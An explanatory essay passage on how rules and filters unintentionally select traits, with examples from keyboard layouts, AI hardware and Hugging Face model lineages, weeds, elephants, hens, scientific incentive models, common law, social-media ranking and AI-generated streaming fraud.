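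Estimates of Dvorak's advantage from research on typing movements are smaller and more believable. Three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would recover the time only after finishing work that would have taken 2,100 hours on QWERTY, so many typists would reasonably decline to switch. Kay replies that a lasting advantage of even a few per cent should win in a market without obstacles to switching, so QWERTY's survival still needs a historical explanation.

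Both sides of the keyboard debate can be right, because they defend different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, accept that past choices persist and that people may regret choices whose results they could not have foreseen. They deny that markets commonly stay with an inferior technology when a worthwhile remedy is available. The keyboard evidence supports them on that point. It also supports David's broader claim that history helped determine which keyboard layout we use, though neither side has shown how much early typing instruction came from independent schools and how much from manufacturers, who could have taught any layout.

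British coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in. Puffert reports an estimate that replacing the small, old-fashioned wagons of the early twentieth century with larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and a railway would save little until most of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

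### The hardware lottery

Computer chips can favour one research method over others, much as typists trained on one keyboard layout favour that layout. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had invented the standard method of training them by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988, but the field did not widely accept such networks until decades later. Training them takes vast numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors handle slowly. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics chips, designed for games, which do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task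 with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Chipmakers have a reason to favour methods that are already popular. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so a maker needs to be confident that customers will still be using the same methods when the chip is ready. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on specialised chips. They may have had other weaknesses too, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

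Most of today's language models are *transformers*, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 partly because it trained efficiently on parallel chips. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the design's success comes from technical merit and how much from its fit with the hardware. In 2024, the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one piece at a time.

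But text diffusion has not needed special hardware to get started. In 2025 the company Inception reported that its diffusion model Mercury could write more than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a standard Nvidia chip. Researchers can also influence what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which helps create a market for it. The history of neural networks looks more like a long delay than permanent lock-in, although they had to wait for suitable chips from an industry that was serving gamers.

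### Family trees of AI models

Developers who build on someone else's AI model often say which one they used, so researchers can trace descent on a large scale. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. A developer can make a new model from an old one by training it further on new data (*fine-tuning*), compressing it, attaching a small add-on, or merging it with another model. A merged model has two or more parents, like an invention in Arthur's account, but merges are much rarer than the other kinds of descent.

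Some models are copied far more than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, including 18 direct children, but only two of those children had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the descriptive labels attached to fine-tuned models and their parents. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would give the opposite result. If a random tenth of the labels changed in each child, it would share 90 per cent of them with its parent and only about 81 per cent with a sibling. Developers must therefore have been making similar changes independently.

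Those changes went in consistent directions:

- **Licences.** About 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs had different licences, and the changes mostly ran from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires developers to pass its terms on. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not forbid those uses. Some of these changes may breach the original agreement.
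- **Languages.** Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the change was strongly towards English.
- **Tasks.** The stated task changed in 23 per cent of cases, often from a general one, such as extracting features from text, to a more specific one, such as classification.
- **Documentation.** A parent's description was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derived models' descriptions contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

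These are changes in labels, and a model whose developer lists only English may still write good French. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. They call the trends "drift", although biologists reserve that word for change by chance.

The trends do not show selection either. They compare parent models with their children, which measures the transmission part of the Price equation. Selection depends on which parents have more children. Suppose half of all models have restrictive licences, every model has the same number of children, and 30 per cent of the restrictive models' children switch to open licences. The open share rises from 50 to 65 per cent in one generation without any selection. The growth of automatic descriptions may have a similarly simple cause. Laufer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning software writes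 the text, in which case an update to one popular tool could change thousands of descriptions at once.

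## How rules select traits that nobody intended

Nobody on Hugging Face decides which models may have descendants. Universities, however, do decide which researchers get a laboratory and students, and rice farmers decide which plants stay in the field. Decisions like these can cause unintended selection, which happens in four steps:

1. Someone sets a filter, a rule or habit that determines which members of a population survive or leave copies.
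2. The filter depends on only some traits, and it applies at one level, such as the single animal or the whole group.
3. Whatever passes the filter multiplies, through seeds, eggs, students or imitation.
4. The copies inherit the survivors' other traits as well, including traits that tend to accompany the ones the filter depends on.

In the invented example, call centres that won contracts for speed went through these steps and came to solve fewer problems. The best real examples come from farming and hunting, where biologists can check which traits the survivors passed on.

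### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass, a serious weed of rice, usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems. In paddies along the Yangtze, one form grows upright and has green stems, so its seedlings look like rice. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* explains that Asian farmers traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. They wanted to get rid of the weed, but they identified it by appearance, so the plants that looked most like rice survived to set seed.

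A modest difference in detection can make a rare trait common within a few generations. Suppose farmers pull up 90 per cent of the sprawling weeds and 60 per cent of the upright ones each season, and each survivor leaves the same number of seeds. The ratio of upright to sprawling weeds then quadruples every season. If upright plants start at 1 per cent of the weeds, they make up 91 per cent after five seasons.

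The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed in the 1930s that weeds come to resemble crops in this way, and biologists now call it *Vavilovian mimicry*. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes a test using the genomes of 328 samples of barnyard grass. The mimics separated from the other plants about 1,000 years ago and are less genetically diverse. Signs of selection in particular regions of the genome, including genes thought to control a plant's shape, are better evidence than the low diversity, which could simply mean that a few plants founded the paddy population.

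The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, the southern Mississippi valley. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because American farmers rely on machines, so nobody picks out weeds by eye.

### Elephants without tusks

During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory. The population fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000. Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) found in *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* that the share of females without tusks rose from 18.5 to 50.9 per cent over the same period. The poaching had favoured tuskless females, which the poachers did not intend.

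To test whether drift could explain the rise, the researchers simulated the same population decline with tusked and tuskless females equally likely to survive. The probability of an increase as large as the real one was about 2 in a million billion. They estimated that tuskless females had survived at about five times the rate of tusked ones. Among females born after the war, 33 per cent had no tusks, which was still well above the pre-war figure, as expected if daughters inherit the trait.

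Tusklessness in Gorongosa's female elephants seems to be linked to the death of male offspring. Nobody has recorded a tuskless male there, and 65.7 per cent of tuskless mothers' young calves were female. A single gene variant on the X chromosome could explain both facts if it removes the tusks of females and kills males before birth. A mother with one copy passes it to half of her offspring, so all her daughters live but half of her sons die. That leaves two daughters for every son, or 66.7 per cent females. If this is right, the killing of tusked elephants also favoured a gene variant that is fatal to males, a correlated response that the poachers did not intend.

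Campbell-Staton and colleagues have not identified the exact mutation, and there are anecdotal reports of tuskless males elsewhere. But the model also helps to explain why tusklessness fell after the war. Only half of a tuskless mother's daughters should lack tusks, so if 50.9 per cent of mothers are tuskless, about 25 per cent of all daughters should be. The observed share was somewhat higher, at 33 per cent of a sample of 91.

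### Hens and the level of selection

Weeders and poachers judged individuals by what they could see. Egg producers ran into trouble because they judged hens individually, though most hens live in groups. Breeders of Dekalb, a commercial American line, selected hens for their egg output when caged alone. These hens had no other birds to peck, so their laying records didn't show how they would treat cage mates.

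Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, explain when this matters, using a theory by the geneticist Bruce Griffing. If genes that raise a hen's own output also tend to lower her neighbours' output, choosing the best individuals makes the group worse. When all n hens in a cage carry such a gene, its effect on each hen's output is

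own effect + (n − 1) × effect on each neighbour

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs but makes each of her cagemates lay 2 fewer. Hens caged alone get the full gain of 10 eggs, so breeders will favour the gene. In a cage of twelve hens that all carry it, each lays 12 fewer eggs (10 − 11 × 2 = −12).

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead housed each father's offspring together and kept or rejected whole cages. Annual mortality in these shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens living alone. Over the same period, eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

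Muir's experiment tested only selection by cage. The evidence about selecting individuals comes from a later comparison, for which Muir and colleagues took a second sample of the Dekalb line after another 20 years of commercial breeding. In single cages, these hens laid more than the other lines. In cages of twelve, 89 per cent had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54 per cent of the unselected line and 20 per cent of the line Muir had selected by cage. The researchers left the hens' beaks untrimmed and the lights bright. Commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, so their losses would have been lower.

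### Goodhart's law

The usual name for rules that backfire is *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People mostly illustrate it with gaming, such as teachers drilling pupils on expected exam questions. Gaming requires someone who knows the measure, but selection can favour a trait without any such knowledge. Barnyard grass evolved to look like rice because farmers weeded out the plants they could tell apart from it.

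Some writers use Goodhart's law more broadly. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide it into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the *regressional* type, the measure is only an imperfect guide to the goal. In the *extremal* type, the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. In the *causal* type, raising the measure does not advance the goal because the measure never caused it. Only the *adversarial* type involves gaming. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The team will miss some better, shorter players, though nobody has cheated. Nothing evolves in this example, because selection would require the chosen players to be copied, say by training the next intake in their style, so that the error in one round carried over into the next.

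In institutions, gaming and selection usually occur together. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any measure used to decide a competition becomes a target for the competitors. It also gives a reason why such measures are imperfect, which is that they have to be available in time for the decision. A journal, for example, cannot know before it publishes a study whether others can replicate it.

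The Price equation can separate selection from change within individual members if someone has kept records of each member. Suppose a university starts to reward publication counts, and the average study in its ten laboratories shrinks from 100 participants to 88. If every laboratory cut its samples by 12 participants, the change happened within laboratories and could be gaming. But selection alone could produce the same decline. Suppose five laboratories always used 120 participants and five always used 80, until three of the first group closed and were replaced by laboratories run by students from the second group, who also used 80.

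Timing also helps to distinguish gaming from selection. Gaming can begin the day the university announces the rule and stop when it drops the rule. Selection is only as fast as the turnover of laboratories, and the laboratories it favoured remain after the rule is gone. If the university keeps the rule secret, laboratories can't game it, but it still affects which of them survive. The hardest case to classify is a laboratory that honestly copies a successful rival's methods. Its behaviour changes, as in gaming, but the methods spread because the rival succeeded, so an observer would need to know whom it copied.

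### A model of bad science

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a model of research in which nobody games anything. It has 100 laboratories, which differ in three inherited traits:

- *power* (W), the chance of detecting an effect that is real
- *effort* (e), on a scale from 1 to 100, which reduces false positives but takes time
- the share of studies that repeat earlier work instead of testing something new

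In each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

If the hypothesis is false, the study supports it anyway with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Suppose that one new hypothesis in ten is true, and that journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The chance that a study of a new hypothesis leads to a paper is then 0.1W + 0.9α, where W is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true and α is the chance of one when it is false.

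At the end of each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods, with an occasional small random change. No laboratory alters its own methods or responds to an incentive.

With power fixed at 0.8 and no replication, the formulas give these results at three levels of effort. The simulations start at the first.

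| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory with the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75, because it starts more studies and more of them produce publishable results. Low-effort laboratories therefore start most of the new laboratories, and in the simulations effort falls while the share of false findings rises. When the simulations instead hold effort fixed and let statistical power evolve, both power and the false-positive rate rise to 1. Every hypothesis is then supported, which Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge is unrealistic.

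The careless laboratory also publishes more true findings, 0.08 per step compared with 0.05, because effort in the model doesn't change the chance of detecting a real effect. It still harms science because readers can't pick out the true findings among so many false ones. In many real fields, sloppy work also misses real effects, which would make low effort more harmful to science than the model suggests, but somewhat less advantageous to the laboratory.

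There is real-world evidence for parts of this process. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published over some five decades. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite repeated appeals from statisticians. This fits their argument, but inertia would produce the same result. There is also evidence that researchers now need more publications to be hired. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Neither finding shows that careless laboratories train more of the next generation's professors, which is the step the model depends on.

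### Why replication fails in the model

Replication did not keep laboratories from becoming careless in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Effort collapsed even though a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a new finding whenever someone failed to replicate one of its results. Forcing half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it.

This happens because the program picks the highest earner of ten laboratories to found a new one. With enough replication, careful laboratories can earn more on average, but the highest earner may still be careless. Suppose five of the ten are careful and earn 10 each. The other five are careless, and each has a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection. A careless laboratory earns 25 if it escapes and loses 75 if it is caught, so it loses 55 on average. But there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five escapes, in which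 case a careless laboratory becomes the founder. Any contest that rewards only the top few favours risky methods in this way, even when those methods do badly on average.

One of the model's results later failed to replicate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rewrote the program from its published description and found a coding error in the original. Laboratories had inherited a replication rate but never used it. The slow rise in this rate that the 2016 paper reported, from 1 to about 8 per cent, was an artefact of the program cutting off values below zero, which let random changes move the rate further up than down.

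In the corrected version, replication takes over almost completely and then declines. A replication always gets published and earns 0.5, while a new finding earns 1. At an effort of 75, most new studies produce nothing publishable, so they earn only 0.125 on average and replicating earns more. Laboratories that replicate carelessly do best because they complete more studies. After about 730,000 steps nearly all research is replication, but by then effort has fallen so far that careless new studies earn more, up to 0.68 each. Effort ends as low as in the original version. Smaldino and McElreath's *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023) accepts the error and keeps the conclusion, which seems fair, although the error also shows that such a model can reach the right end point by a badly wrong path.

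### Changing the filter

If the trouble comes from what the filter rewards, selecting at random instead should not help much. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens tested this in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), using a model in which studies cost money and laboratories compete for grants. Careless methods spread more slowly when grants were awarded by lottery than when they went to the most-published laboratories, but the long-run result was no better. A neutral lottery cannot counteract hiring that still favours long publication lists.

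Publishing negative results would remove the advantage of carelessness if journals and employers valued them as much as positive ones, because every study would then yield one paper, whatever its false-positive rate. In the simulations, however, even a small remaining preference for positive results still gave careless methods an advantage. Better peer review kept false findings out of print, but it did not make the laboratories more careful unless it was nearly perfect.

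The best practical option was a lottery with an entry requirement. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates of 30 per cent or more cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent in many simulations. But the funder in the model knows each laboratory's false-positive rate, which nobody can observe directly. The model also drops the earlier assumption that careful work is slower, and Smaldino and colleagues say restoring it would probably weaken the remedies.

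Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin challenged the pessimistic conclusion of the 2016 model more directly in *The natural selection of good science* (2020). In their model, laboratories can put effort into theory before running tests, so that the hypotheses they test are more likely to be true. This could restore careful methods even without replication. How far the result applies to a field depends on whether its theories are good enough to pick out such hypotheses.

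Another proposal draws on Muir's work with hens. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, imagine a hiring committee choosing between Amber, who has six papers, and Kotrina, who has two. Amber cuts corners, exploits her students and writes poor reviews, while Kotrina checks her code and helps her colleagues. Publication counts measure what each scientist produces, but not how much she helps or harms everyone else's work. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding groups as well as individuals.

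One weakness in the analogy is that each of Muir's cages held a family, while a university department recruits from many places. The birds in a peaceful cage therefore had similar genes and produced peaceful offspring, but a department's success may have little to do with habits that its members share and would take elsewhere. Rewarding whole departments could still encourage people to help each other, but more through incentives than through selection.

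### Paper mills and AI-written papers

The 2016 model left out cheats, who are growing in number in real science. *Paper mills* are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, compared with about every 15 years for the whole scientific literature. The buyers know which measure they are exploiting, so this is the usual form of Goodhart's law. Selection may also act on the mills, much as it did on the barnyard grass, because mills with better disguises will expand while others lose customers when editors recognise their products.

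Formulaic papers are harder to classify. In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* paper, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues examined 341 articles that each linked a single factor to a health condition using NHANES, a public American health survey. An average of four such articles appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Many tested a single association even though the condition had several causes, or used only part of the available data without explaining why. AI tools and paper mills may have contributed to the increase, but some of the researchers probably copied a method that had worked for others, which is how Smaldino and McElreath expected poor methods to spread.

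AI has also made fluent writing a less reliable sign of careful work. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who seemed to have started writing with language models later posted about a third more papers on the preprint site arXiv. More sophisticated prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without such help, but with a worse chance in papers that showed signs of AI writing. An editor who still judges papers by their fluency will now let through more weak ones. None of these studies follows authors' careers, so they cannot show whether the most prolific users of AI get more of the jobs and train more of the students.

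### Courts and efficient rules

Unintended selection can also improve an institution. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest separately argued that the common law, the rules judges make by deciding cases, could become more efficient even if no judge cared about efficiency. An inefficient rule, in their sense, leaves the people it affects worse off in total than some alternative would.

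Suppose that sparks from trains set fire to crops, and the law makes railways pay for the damage. The railways could prevent the fires for 100 a year and the farmers for 60, so making the farmers responsible would save 40. In Rubin's argument, both sides expect many more such cases, so they care about the rule as well as the current dispute. The railways would spend up to 100 a year to overturn the rule, and the farmers up to 60 to keep it. The railways therefore keep going to court until they win. Once the rule has changed, the farmers have only 60 to gain by reversing it and the railways have 100 to lose, so the farmers are more likely to settle.

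Priest's version doesn't depend on litigants taking such a long view. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, which give people more reason to go to court instead of settling, so courts get more chances to replace bad rules than good ones. Suppose people litigate an inefficient rule in 30 per cent of years and an efficient one in 10 per cent, and judges decide by tossing a coin. Each year, judges then have a 15 per cent chance of replacing an inefficient rule with an efficient one, and a 5 per cent chance of doing the reverse. In the long run, the law is efficient 15/(15 + 5) = 75 per cent of the time. This selection works without rules being copied, because efficient rules last longer.

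In the same calculation, the effect disappears if judges choose the inefficient rule three times out of four. Both chances become 7.5 per cent, and the law is efficient only half the time. William Landes and Richard Posner objected in 1979 that litigation can also entrench a rule. When a court upholds a bad rule, it adds a precedent for that rule, so the rules that people challenge most often may end up with the most precedents supporting them.

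Rubin saw that his argument depends on who goes to court. An insurance company expects thousands of future cases, while an accident victim expects none. The company will therefore spend money to get a favourable rule, whether or not the rule is efficient, and can settle any case that might set a precedent against it. The law then shifts towards the interests of frequent litigants. Gillian Hadfield added in 1992 that judges learn only from the disputes that reach them. When people comply with a costly rule, there is no lawsuit, so the courts may never hear about the cost.

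In 2010, Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer tested for the predicted improvement. They tracked one American rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial losses, through 461 appeal court decisions about construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The states converged for a while on applying the rule, but then courts made more and more exceptions, and the states diverged. If the selection of rules were strong, the states should have moved closer together. But one rule in one industry cannot settle the matter, and 35 years may be too short.

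## Selection on online platforms

Social media platforms sort new material every second, whereas courts can take decades to replace a rule. Users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software chooses which posts each user sees. It typically predicts how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each candidate post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed.

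A ranked feed is a selective environment. Posts vary, the ranking rule determines how many people see each one, and posts that more people see tend to get copied more. Some copies are exact reposts. Others are loose, as when creators imitate a post that spread or repeat a success of their own. Engineers choose the ranking signals and weights without knowing what people will post in response, so the traits that spread may be ones the engineers never considered.

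What users see can change because the platform shows a different mix of posts, because creators learn, or because some creators leave. For example, a platform might have 100 pages that post equally often, 80 calm and 20 angry, and start giving each angry post twice the exposure of a calm one. The creators of the calm pages might then notice that angry posts do well and make a tenth of their own posts angry. Later, 20 of the calm pages might lose so many readers that they close.

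| Stage | Angry share of posts written | Angry share of posts seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20% | 20% |
| The rule takes effect | 20% | 33% |
| Calm pages learn | 28% | 44% |
| Some calm pages close | 32.5% | 49% |

If the platform then drops the rule, the angry share of what people see falls at once to 32.5 per cent. It won't return to 20 per cent unless the remaining pages change their habits again or new calm pages open. An experiment that drops the rule for a few hundred users can measure only the immediate fall, because everyone else goes on posting as before.

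### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that prompted conversation, especially between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, head of the News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) and gave a friend's request for advice as an example of such a post. He warned that publishers and businesses would reach fewer people, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. According to Fortune (2018), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that product teams would now aim for "more meaningful social interactions".

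The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the scale from an internal note of December 2017:

- a like: 1 point
- a reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text: 5 points
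- a reply to an event invitation: 15 points
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment with about five different words counted as significant and earned 30 points before the multiplier. A stranger's insult of that length was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as much as a friend's like if friends had a multiplier of 1. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people about what feedback they found meaningful, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare earned as much as five likes.

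That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content or fall behind. In an internal study that November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. Another researcher there wrote in 2019 that many things that generate engagement leave users "divided and depressed", according to CBS News.

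Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but used what worked. This is evidence of learning, and of Goodhart's law in its familiar form, since the parties knew what the feed rewarded. But the evidence rests on the parties' own estimates, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them.

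The evidence that the change drove publishers out is weaker. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at the local news site Topix, which another company bought the next year. Breitbart is a combative right-wing site, so its loss counts against the idea that the new rule simply rewarded anger. Facebook was also showing less public content of every kind.

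In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for Facebook that the company did not ignore inconvenient research, and that some proposed fixes involve trade-offs worse than the problem. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that the new measure was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. These are reasonable objections to an account based mostly on memos and complaints. Experiments that give similar people different feeds or feedback can address some of them.

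### Learned outrage and ranked anger

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether people learn from likes and shares to post more outrage. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2–3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already adjusted.

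Such a correlation could have other causes, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post on a simulated platform. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants came to choose them more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead.

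*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what a ranking rule promotes before anyone has learned to respond to it. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, the study compared the first ten tweets in the user's engagement-ranked feed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

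The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants were slightly keener overall to see tweets like the ranked ones, but less keen on the ranked political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. This suggests that the software was not simply showing people the political tweets they wanted.

One reason may be that people reply to things they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted among those posts tended not to match them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a repeat of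 the study found a slight match for Republicans.

The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values much better than the posts they replied to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if someone replies to argue, the software may show them more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replying has this effect, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 participants.

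Hostile posts can also affect how people feel about their opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of X users for a week during the 2024 American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024 preprint, published in *Science* in 2025). A political post counted as hostile if a language model found in it at least four of eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, some had these posts moved down their feeds, some had extra ones inserted, and the rest kept their ordinary feeds.

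People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each difference equals about three years of the trend in American polarisation, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they scrolled, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in either.

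### Why changing the feed may do little

Other field studies found hardly any effect on attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

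In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

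The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts. Among those who switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switch the ranking off keep the accounts they found through it, so it still affects what they see in the chronological feed. The asymmetry may also partly reflect who took part, because only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they may have differed from the rest. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties.

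A simulation suggests that some of these problems can arise without an elaborate ranking rule. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform where language models with different personas could post, repost and follow one another. The simulated users formed like-minded clusters, a small elite got most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed and hidden engagement counts, produced modest improvements at best, and some made matters worse.

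Reposting explains how this can happen. When users repost something, they show it to others, who may then follow its author and see more of that author's posts. Users therefore filter content even if the platform's engineers add no filter of their own. It is uncertain how strong this effect is among real people, because language models may repost partisan material more readily than humans do.

Differences in what the studies could detect explain most of the apparent conflict between them. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets, whereas the Meta researchers measured general attitudes weeks later. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, while a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. None of the field experiments changed the ranking rule for everyone, so creators' incentives stayed the same.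 A small effect in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a platform-wide change. That effect could be larger, because creators would adapt, or still small, because users would keep reposting the same things.

### AI-generated music and streaming royalties

Payment rules, like ranking rules, can favour some material over the rest. Many music services pool their subscription income and divide it according to each track's share of all plays. If a play earns half a cent, a track with 400 plays earns two dollars. That would not repay a musician for a day in the studio, but it can repay someone who made the track in a minute with an AI generator.

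Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39 per cent of new uploads. A year earlier the figure had been about 10,000. Few people chose to listen to these tracks, and Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of their plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue.

An American indictment from 2024 shows why a fraudster would want so many tracks. Prosecutors alleged that a musician in North Carolina had used automated accounts to play AI-generated songs. By his own calculation, 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 daily plays, worth about $3,300 a day or $1.2 million a year. That many plays of one song would attract attention, so he spread them over thousands of songs. The services' checks for suspicious popularity had made a huge catalogue valuable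 to fraudsters, who could use AI to produce one cheaply.

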